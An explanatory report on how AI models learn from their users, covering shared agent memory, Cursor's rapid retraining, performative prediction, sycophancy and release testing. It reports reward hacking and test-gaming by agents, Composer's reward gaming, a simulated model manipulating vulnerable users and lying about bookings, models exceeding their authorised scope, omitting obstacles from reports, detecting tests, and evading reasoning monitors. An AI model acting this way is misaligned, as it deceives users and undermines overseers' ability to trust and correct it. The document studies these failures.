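Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot in public. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. Many of the worst were users' own words, which Tay copied when they told it to "repeat after me". This copying wasn't pooled learning, because the command worked without changing how Tay answered anyone else. Tay also gave some offensive replies without the command, and Microsoft had promoted it as getting smarter the more people talked to it. But Microsoft didn't publish a detailed account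 of how Tay stored and reused what people told it, so it's unclear how much Tay learned from its users.

### What agents copy from each other

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides much better evidence about contact between running copies. The study has 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code specially to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

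Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work, though the model's weights never changed. Some models were less susceptible, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

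The larger experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the next round and 30% did so three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the 30% fell to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

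That comparison alone doesn't prove that the neighbours were the cause, because Vaid didn't control which unplanted agents cheated, and therefore which agents had a cheating neighbour. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest agents fail the test was enough to raise cheating from 0% to 14%. The experiments with the shared file are stronger evidence because they changed one thing at a time. The spread also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

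Flagging cheats didn't stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the file cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. This suggests that the developer of a shared memory should delete bad entries rather than leave them with a warning, although Vaid didn't test deletion.

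The shared file resembles a small live memory, because one agent adds its work and others act on it soon afterwards. But the file held only recent answers to the same problem, and the agents didn't have to search for them or decide what was worth saving. Vaid's closest test of stored memory, in which a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, found a much weaker effect. When the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, the fresh agent cheated on a new problem 39% of the time. Agents who saw the cheat and stayed in the same conversation did so 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those who had seen an empty file. The notes passed on little of the habit, and Vaid leaves open whether a cheat saved in a shared memory, or in a training set, would have lasting effects.

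## Does the delay between conversation and new model matter?

A shared store can carry the library setting from Lyon to Osaka within minutes. With retraining, the wait depends on the developer's schedule. Most developers release a new model every few weeks or months, but the company behind the code editor Cursor has released one every two hours.

### Chatbots: weeks to months

The interval between releases can be much shorter than the delay between a conversation and a model trained on it, because a developer can train a new model on old data. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in January 2025, ten weeks after its previous update. But OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give June 2024 as the end of its training data, so even the newest text was seven months old. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, the gap between the end of the training data and the release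 was about four months, according to *gpt-6-astra is live in both the default and svip groups* (2026), a notice from APIYI, a company that resells access to models. These dates probably describe the general text a model learns from first. The conversations used in later stages of training could be newer, and OpenAI's notes don't date them.

OpenAI releases named models roughly one to three months apart. 9to5Mac lists GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after 11 weeks, according to the date in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI also makes smaller changes between these releases. In 2026 it announced updates to ChatGPT's Instant models, which handle everyday questions, on February 10, March 3, March 16 and May 28, 13 to 73 days apart. It said that the March 3 version "directly reflects user feedback",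 but did not say whether it trained the model on that feedback or staff only used it to decide what to fix.

Some updates don't involve training. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions a model reads before every conversation. If staff rewrite those instructions because some users complained, that is also pooled learning, and it can take effect as soon as someone saves the new text.

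Grok may change faster. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that Musk's AI company, then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 five weeks after Grok 4.5. Earlier that year, Musk said that Grok 4.20 was getting weekly upgrades based on real-world use, according to a vendor's blog post, BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026). No general chatbot appears to have a shorter interval. Musk's statement doesn't establish that each upgrade involved training on that week's conversations, and later versions have gone through the usual stages. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) described a model that had finished initial training, was starting reinforcement learning, and would then go to a limited group of users.

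### Cursor Tab: two hours

Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, Tab predicts their next edit. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor shows the suggestion, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key.

Too many wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), explain how Cursor taught it this with rewards. In a simplified version, the model gets 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

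0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises its reward will therefore show the first and hold back the second, even though nobody gave it a 25% rule. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

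GitHub Copilot had an alternative in 2022, a separate small model that scored the situation and blocked suggestions scoring below 15%. Cursor instead changed the weights of the model that writes the suggestions. It used a *policy gradient*, which calculates how to adjust the weights to raise the average reward:

direction of change = average of [ reward × ∇ log π(suggestion | code) ]

Here π is the probability that the model makes that suggestion for that code, and ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to increase that probability. Training makes suggestions more likely when users accept them and less likely when users reject them.

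The formula holds only if the suggestions come from the model that Cursor is adjusting. After one adjustment, the existing data come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new one and collect data on how users react to it. This took between 1.5 and 2 hours for each step. Users were in effect part of the training process, since each step depended on their response to the last.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. So the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. If Tab had suggested a longer timeout to the Lyon programmer, the programmer's rejection could have made that suggestion slightly less likely in Osaka two hours later. The rejection wouldn't have taught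 Tab the missing setting, because this method adjusts only the suggestions the model made.

### Composer: five hours

Composer, another Cursor model, carries out longer tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights and releases the new checkpoint if automated tests show that it isn't significantly worse than the old one.

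Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. The improved version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor's account doesn't include the number of users, the margins of error or the number of cycles behind them. Still, users got a measurably better model because of what other users had done shortly before.

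The model also learned two ways to get better rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

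The other problem was harder to see because it involved asking the user clarifying questions, which is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions instead, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Without intervention, the rate at which it edited code would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change by monitoring that rate, and modified the reward to stabilise it.

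Slow drift like this is a particular danger of frequent releases. Suppose each checkpoint makes 1% fewer edits than the one before. A test that compares only neighbouring checkpoints might not distinguish such a small difference from noise. But with a new checkpoint every five hours, the model would be making 28% fewer edits after a week, or 33 checkpoints.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such gaming is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, but argue that it's also harder to get away with. In a simulation, cheating just earns the model a higher score, whereas real users complain because they have work to finish. This argument is fair for code, which users can run, but much weaker for work they can't check, like that of Kongsilp's customer-service agent.

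They also have a technical argument against waiting. If the model being adjusted differs too much from the one that produced the data, training gets harder and is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A slower schedule therefore isn't necessarily safer, at least for this method.

It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) doesn't mention it. The announcement describes training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and inserting written hints where the model went wrong. The hints are much like the hindsight method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Cursor was still serving Composer 2.5 in November 2026, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) recorded a fault in the service.

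The method could spread to a general chatbot. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI bought Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it. Cursor has said the two companies are combining their data and training techniques for a much larger model. Cursor has also considered tailoring Composer to individual organisations. A version trained only on one company's sessions would pool learning among colleagues but not between companies.

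### Retraining on data the model has influenced

People react to the model they have, so a released model influences the data its successor trains on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a mathematical theory of this effect. In its opening example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely, and the bank's records then seem to confirm its prediction.

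Let *D*(*w*) be the data people produce when a model with weights *w* is in use, and let ℓ(*z*; *w*) measure how badly that model does on an example *z*. Each round of retraining picks the weights that do best on data from the previous round:

*wₜ₊₁* = the *w* that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; *w*), with *z* drawn from *D*(*wₜ*)

A model is *performatively stable* if it is already the best fit to the behaviour it causes, so retraining on that behaviour gives back the same model.

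Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, use an example simple enough to work out by hand. The model estimates an average, and the average itself shifts in response to the last estimate:

*xₜ₊₁* = μ + ε*xₜ*

Here μ is what the data would show without any influence from the model, and ε is the strength of the feedback. To make this concrete, suppose *x* is the number of compliments an assistant pays in a typical conversation. People who have never used a flattering assistant reward one compliment. As they get used to more, they come to expect more, so their ratings favour one compliment plus half the number the current model pays. With μ = 1 and ε = ½, an assistant that starts at 0 goes through these values:

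0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.938, 1.969, 1.984, …

Each round halves the remaining distance to 2. At 2 the process stops, because 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. After seven rounds the value is within 1% of 2. How long that takes depends only on the interval between rounds:

| Interval | Comparable release schedule | Time for seven rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Cursor Tab | 14 hours |
| 5 hours | Composer | 35 hours |
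| 1 week | Grok 4.20, by Musk's account | 7 weeks |
| 5 weeks | Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 | 8 months |
| 3 months | A new named model each quarter | 21 months |

In this model, a longer interval between retrainings delays the outcome but doesn't change it. A developer that retrains every three months ends up with the same flattering assistant as one that retrains every five hours, but much later.

The model that retraining settles on may not be a good one. The assistant ends up giving twice as many compliments as people originally wanted, and the calculation doesn't include whether that is good for them. Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate. In one of their examples, a model predicts a biased coin, and a bolder prediction makes the coin more biased. Retraining settles on a strength of μ / (1 − ε), but the most accurate model has a strength of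 μ / (1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, these are 0.125 and 0.167. The bolder model is more accurate because it makes the coin easier to predict. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be making its users more predictable. Ordinary retraining doesn't aim for this, but a developer that optimised directly for the long-run score might.

### When feedback is strong

Retraining reaches a stable point only if people don't react too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges when

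ε × β / γ < 1

In this condition, ε limits how much the data can shift when the weights change, β limits how abruptly the training signal can change, and γ measures how clearly one set of weights fits the data better than others. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the compliments example, β and γ are both 1, so this factor is one half.

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In the paper's simplest case, the true outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the model's prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A longer interval between retrainings doesn't fix this, and it keeps each wrong version in use for longer.

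The interval matters more as the feedback gets stronger. If ε is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the assistant approaches ten compliments and needs 44 rounds to get within 1% of that limit. This takes nine days at five-hour intervals and 11 years at three-month intervals. The developer would surely have replaced the whole product within 11 years, so in practice the assistant would never get that close on the slower schedule.

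If ε is 1.1, the number of compliments grows without limit. It reaches 4.6 after four rounds, which take 20 hours on the fast schedule and a year on the slow one. After a week on the fast schedule, it is above 200. People would have stopped using the assistant by then, but the example shows that a delay is most valuable when nothing in the process stops a trend, because someone outside the process then has to stop it and needs time to do so.

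### Releasing often or rarely

The compliments example assumes that each round collects enough data to fit people's current behaviour exactly. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied the more realistic case in which examples arrive one at a time and the developer chooses how many to collect before each release. With *greedy deploy*, the developer adjusts the model after every example and releases it immediately. With *lazy deploy*, the developer makes many adjustments before each release. They proved that, under conditions like those above, both lead to the same stable point.

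Whether frequent or infrequent releases work better depends on the strength of the feedback, meaning how much each release changes people's behaviour. In simulations, frequent releases got closer to the stable point when feedback was weak, because each adjustment was useful and hardly disturbed the next. Infrequent releases did better when feedback was strong, because people's behaviour stays the same between releases and the model can learn it properly before the next release changes it.

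A second simulation used a credit-scoring dataset of 18,357 people. In it, a bank scores loan applicants, and the applicants alter details such as their number of credit lines to look safer. When the applicants could react far more strongly than the proofs allow for, releasing new models infrequently clearly worked better.

Infrequent release also needs fewer releases, though the developer has to collect more data. To bring the error, measured as a squared distance, down to δ, frequent release takes roughly 1/δ releases and infrequent release takes roughly 1/δ^(1/α), where α sets how quickly the batches of data grow. For δ = 0.01 and α = 2, ignoring constants, that is 100 releases against 10. So a rule requiring longer gaps between releases would not necessarily stop a developer from reaching the same result, and it might even help the developer where users react strongly.

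These results apply only loosely to chatbots. The proofs require a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, and the loss used to train a large language model doesn't have that shape. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to neural networks by making the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its weights. The basic theory also assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way, although people and the world change for other reasons too. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites later work that lets this response vary over time.

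The basic theory's most important limitation for comparing schedules is that it assumes people adapt fully to each model before the next round. Nobody gets used to a more flattering assistant in five hours. If habits take a month to form, seven rounds of the compliments example can't finish in 35 hours, however often the developer releases a new model. On a very fast schedule, the speed of the loop would depend on how quickly users' habits change. Programmers react to a bad suggestion in seconds, so Tab's loop could run at close to full speed.

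### What a longer delay buys

A longer interval gives people outside the company time to notice harm before another round of training builds on it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o four days after announcing it. That June, it withdrew an update to its o4-mini model in less than a week, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. On a five-hour schedule, 19 more rounds could run in four days, and each could train on conversations with the faulty model. On a three-month schedule, the developer could withdraw the model before the next round began and exclude those conversations from it.

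A three-month cycle would also leave far fewer releases to monitor, four a year instead of the 1,752 that a five-hour cycle allows. An outside researcher who needs two weeks to test a model could study all four, but on the five-hour cycle the model would have changed 67 times before the first study was finished.

Waiting also allows better feedback to arrive. Users usually react to Composer's edits within an hour, but an edit might cause a fault that only appears the following month. A model that trains every five hours therefore learns mostly from first impressions. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but more informative as its agents take on longer tasks and users judge the finished work. A developer that waited three months could check which of its fixes had lasted, but it would have to collect that information deliberately, because waiting doesn't make users' first impressions more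 informative.

A longer delay also gives users time to delete a conversation before a model trains on it. If the Lyon programmer realises the next morning that the conversation named an unreleased product, a developer that trains a new model every three months may not have started the next run, and deleting the conversation could keep it out of the training data. If the developer trained a new model every five hours, the next one would already have trained on the conversation.

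How much the delay slows overall learning depends on whether discoveries build on one another. If they are independent, a system updated every three months stays three months behind the faster one. But one discovery may lead to the next, as it would if the library setting let the Osaka programmer find a second fix, which then let someone in Lagos find a third. If each discovery has to wait for a release containing the last, a chain of ten takes 50 hours in the faster system and two and a half years in the slower one. This second case is closer to what worries people about Patel's model that learns every job at once. A minimum delay would slow that model down, though users could avoid the wait by sharing their discoveries directly.

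A delay also slows repairs. If the programmer in Lyon planted advice to use a dangerous setting, a developer that releases every five hours could remove it through training the same day. On a quarterly schedule, the advice could stay in use for months unless the developer made an exception. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI said that X's millions of users let it quickly find faults and update the model, CBS News reported. Fast updates can spread a fault as well as remove it, so a minimum delay would need an exemption for withdrawing a model or restoring an earlier checkpoint.

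A delay also doesn't ensure that anyone examines the model before release. A developer could finish a checkpoint, leave it on a server for three months and release it without further tests. The developer would have satisfied a rule requiring a delay, but the Osaka programmer would receive the same model as without one.

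## What do human review and pre-release tests catch?

Developers can use the wait before a release to look for problems, and they have four main ways to do so. Terms like "human review" and "safety testing" tend to run them together, although each check examines something different:

| Check | What the developer examines | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a sample | Some of the conversations, in full | Rare lessons, and patterns too slight to notice in one conversation |
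| Automated filters | Every conversation, for problems the developer has specified | Unforeseen problems, and false claims that look ordinary |
| Tests of the finished checkpoint | The new model's answers to chosen requests | Behaviour that those requests don't bring out |
| Staged release and rollback | The new model's effect on real users | Harm that users don't notice, or that happens before the rollback |

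The first two checks look at the material a model will learn from. Only the last two look at what it has learned.

### Who reads the conversations?

OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors read users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support or fix a fault in the product, handle legal matters, and improve its models. Opting out of training prevents only the last of these uses. OpenAI logs all access, and its staff must complete security and privacy training before they get access. It also sends selected content to contractors, who label it for use in training or safety work.

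These rules control who may look at a conversation, but they don't guarantee that anyone will read it before OpenAI trains on it. Reviewers could read only a small fraction of conversations at this scale. Suppose 1,000 reviewers each read 1,000 conversations a week. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users had only one conversation, the reviewers would read one in 1,200, so the Lyon programmer's discovery would almost certainly reach the training data unread.

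Reviewing a sample of conversations is much better at revealing common problems than rare ones. If 1% of conversations contain an obvious fault, a reviewer who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of seeing it. But a model can also learn patterns that no single conversation reveals. Suppose users approve of 55% of answers that agree with them and 50% of other answers. Each approval looks reasonable by itself. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a reviewer would have to suspect it already, sort the answers by whether they agree with the user, and compare about 1,600 of each kind. A model can learn the same difference in training without anyone suspecting it.

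A reviewer who reads and accepts the Lyon conversation approves its text, but not what the model will learn from it. The model might learn the name of the setting, a general distrust of longer timeouts, or the programmer's curt way of writing, and training determines which. The reviewer also can't tell from the text whether the setting is safe, since a lying programmer could have written the same messages.

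### Filtering a model that learns from approval

Software can check every conversation, as OpenAI's filter for personal details does. Filtering out bad lessons is harder, because the developer has to specify in advance what makes a lesson bad. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such filters work when a model learns from users' approval.

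The researchers simulated periodic retraining on a small scale. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on those with especially positive or negative ratings, then used the new version for the next round.

The conversations covered four situations, and when all the simulated users rewarded bad answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. As a chatbot therapist, it encouraged users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When users asked for advice about trying something harmful for the first time, it left out the risks. When they asked political questions, it agreed with extreme views. When a ticket-booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, it lied that the booking had gone through.

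Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers next made only 2% of the therapy users respond that way. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At first the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible, but the result held without that hint. Feedback from a few users had changed the shared weights in a way that affected only the advice given to people like them.

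This kind of fault is hard to find with standard tests. On public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them too readily), the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original. The benchmark questions didn't contain the cues that set off the bad behaviour. But someone who read 300 of the model's therapy conversations would expect to find about six with vulnerable users.

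Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the problem by having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. They tried giving the filter a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected answers as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the trained model from lying about its success, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The filter missed these questions because they looked harmless.

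Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data didn't help much either, even when they made up three quarters of it. In the therapy conversations, this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's benchmark scores. A developer that relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

Another language model could often detect the more blatant behaviour when given answers to requests like those used in training. Usually only the developer can run that test, because outsiders don't have the training conversations. An outside auditor who has only the finished model would have to guess which kinds of users to imitate.

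The main weakness of these experiments is that every user was simulated. Some of the situations were also contrived. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this about the advice conversations, where the simulated users had a good experience after choosing the harmful option, but they cite a study from the same period that found similar effects from training on real people's feedback in lower-stakes tasks. In Kongsilp's 2026 experiments, a related problem arose without deliberate manipulation when customer-service agents learned from customers who sincerely thanked them for failed work. The best evidence about real users comes from ChatGPT.

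### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of the episode, the fuller of which is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had already released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff usually tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model.

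In training, the model first learned to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then went through reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

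Each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Let λ be the weight that training gives to users' approval:

reward = (1 − λ) × main signal + λ × approval

Suppose a model is trained on a weighted average of two scores, the main signal and approval. An honest answer gets 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If a change raises the weight on approval from 0 to 0.3, the honest answer still wins by 0.85 to 0.69, and a test of that change finds nothing wrong. If a second change raises the weight by another 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer has to test the combined model as well as each change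 separately.

OpenAI tested the combined model on standard sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests, which mostly concerned harm by malicious users and could block a release. Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users.

The model generally did well on the standard questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this unease against the favourable results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

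The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same feedback the update had added to training. If people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will get good ratings. The testers' impressions were more useful because they came from a different source.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users the next day. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

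The GPT‑4o update passed its pre-release checks and then spread sycophancy, learned partly from users, to everyone who used the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. It's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings, because OpenAI thinks they probably amplified it but hasn't published a test with the rating signal removed. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general. A per-user memory rule would therefore not have removed every cause.

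OpenAI could return to the earlier model quickly because it still had the checkpoint and didn't have to find and remove the sycophancy from the weights. However, restoring a checkpoint also undoes any changes in the update that worked. It can't undo decisions people made on the model's advice, and any notes the assistant saved about people during those days would presumably have stayed in their per-user memory.

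Real use exposed in three days a fault that the tests had missed, but this fault was unusually easy to notice. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, as in the simulated therapy conversations, the overall figures might hardly have changed. The people affected might also have been the least likely to complain.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates and their known limitations. In its shorter account, it said it would change how it used feedback, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would change the training signal, whereas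 most of the other changes are meant to catch a bad model after training.

### Release gates in 2026

By autumn 2026, OpenAI was publishing test results for updates as well as for major models. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two models, with tests of deception, mental-health conversations and cases that users had flagged.

Pre-release tests can also keep a model from being released. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to put the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said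 the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, describes these as tests of whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions.

OpenAI made the opposite decision from the one in April 2025, but this time it had tests for the behaviour in question. Such tests often follow a failure. OpenAI added sycophancy tests after the GPT-4o update. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on this test the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded its scope 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

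If a model gets through 1,000 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. If 1.2 billion people each made one request of the kind tested, that rate would produce 3.6 million failures. The requests in a test may also differ from the ones people make. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

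Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on actual use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI included challenging requests from its live products in its safety tests. It also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating its staff's coding work with Codex, according to the system card. Choosing a checkpoint with tests built from users' conversations is also pooled learning, so a broad per-user memory rule would forbid some of the tests that make a release gate more reliable.

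Outside testers can catch other problems. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant, tested with its separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused requests to help evade biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every one. Variants with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the problem SecureBio found was that the model itself didn't back up the filters. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. In the 18 days between getting access and delivering that report, Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce 86 new checkpoints. Cursor's cycle relied on automated tests, and the model was still able to game its rewards.

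GPT-6.2 Astra also shows that release decisions depend on judgement, and that a worse result on one test doesn't automatically block a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its actions. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The two problems may have differed in kind or severity.

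Mowshowitz also highlights a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, passing a pre-release test is weaker evidence of how it will behave with users.

OpenAI distinguishes this from what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee its work. A model can do that without deciding whether it's in a test, and such thinking may not remain visible in the reasoning it writes out. Some monitors look for problems by reading that written reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading them in some tests. Visible reasoning can also mislead. When the models that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful advice, they usually justified it in their private notes by appealing to the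 user's well-being.

### Could shared memories wait for approval?

A developer could apply the same four checks to a live shared memory, most simply by holding each new entry until a person approved it. In one respect, the reviewer could check more closely than retraining allows, because each lesson is written out in words. The reviewer could accept the library setting and reject a sentence that named the Lyon programmer's unreleased product.

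The amount of review work depends on how many entries conversations produce. If one in 1,000 of OpenAI's weekly users produced an entry each week, reading the resulting 1.2 million entries at two minutes each would be full-time work for 1,000 reviewers. If every user produced one a week, it would take a million reviewers. The developer could reduce the work by grouping similar entries or considering only those that several users had reported, but then a lesson known only to the programmer in Lyon would not be considered until others found it too.

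Two minutes is also too short to install a library and test a setting. The developer could instead ask the first few users whether the advice worked, much as Stack Overflow's service collects reports from agents. That would catch a setting that did nothing, but it might not catch the malicious version, which switches off a security check. If that check was causing the dropped connections, users would report that the advice worked.

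Approving entries one at a time also repeats a weakness in the GPT-4o process, where changes that looked good separately did harm when combined. One entry might recommend a setting that is safe only on a private network, and another might explain how to open that network to the public. A store of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs, far too many for people to check by hand.

A developer could test entries in combination by saving a version of the whole store and testing the model with that version, as it would test a checkpoint. Ordinary tests would miss most entries, though, because few test questions would cause the search to retrieve something as specific as an entry about an obscure library. The developer would need at least one question for each entry. It could write these fairly easily because it can read the entries, whereas nobody has a list of the lessons in a model's weights.

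Alibaba's SkillClaw prototype already does something like this by testing revised skills overnight. A developer could add human approval for riskier subjects, then try each new version of the store on a small share of users. Saved versions would let the developer restore the previous day's store if the new one caused trouble, though agents may already have acted on a bad entry or copied it into other records. Entries awaiting a decision would have to stay hidden from other agents, because the agents in Vaid's experiments often copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them.

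Each of these checks reduces the speed that makes a live store useful. With overnight tests, the library setting would reach Osaka the next morning instead of within minutes. If the developer also required human approval and a week's trial with a few users, the wait would be longer than the interval between Cursor's retrained models.

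## How do existing rules treat retraining and learning in use?

Regulators in other fields have already had to decide how to treat products that change after approval. US medical-device law lets manufacturers get future changes approved in advance. The European Union has a similar exemption for high-risk AI, while its aviation regulator has so far given guidance only for models that stop learning before they go into service.

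### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many medical devices before they go on sale. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. For a device that uses machine learning, this could mean a new application every time the manufacturer retrains the model.

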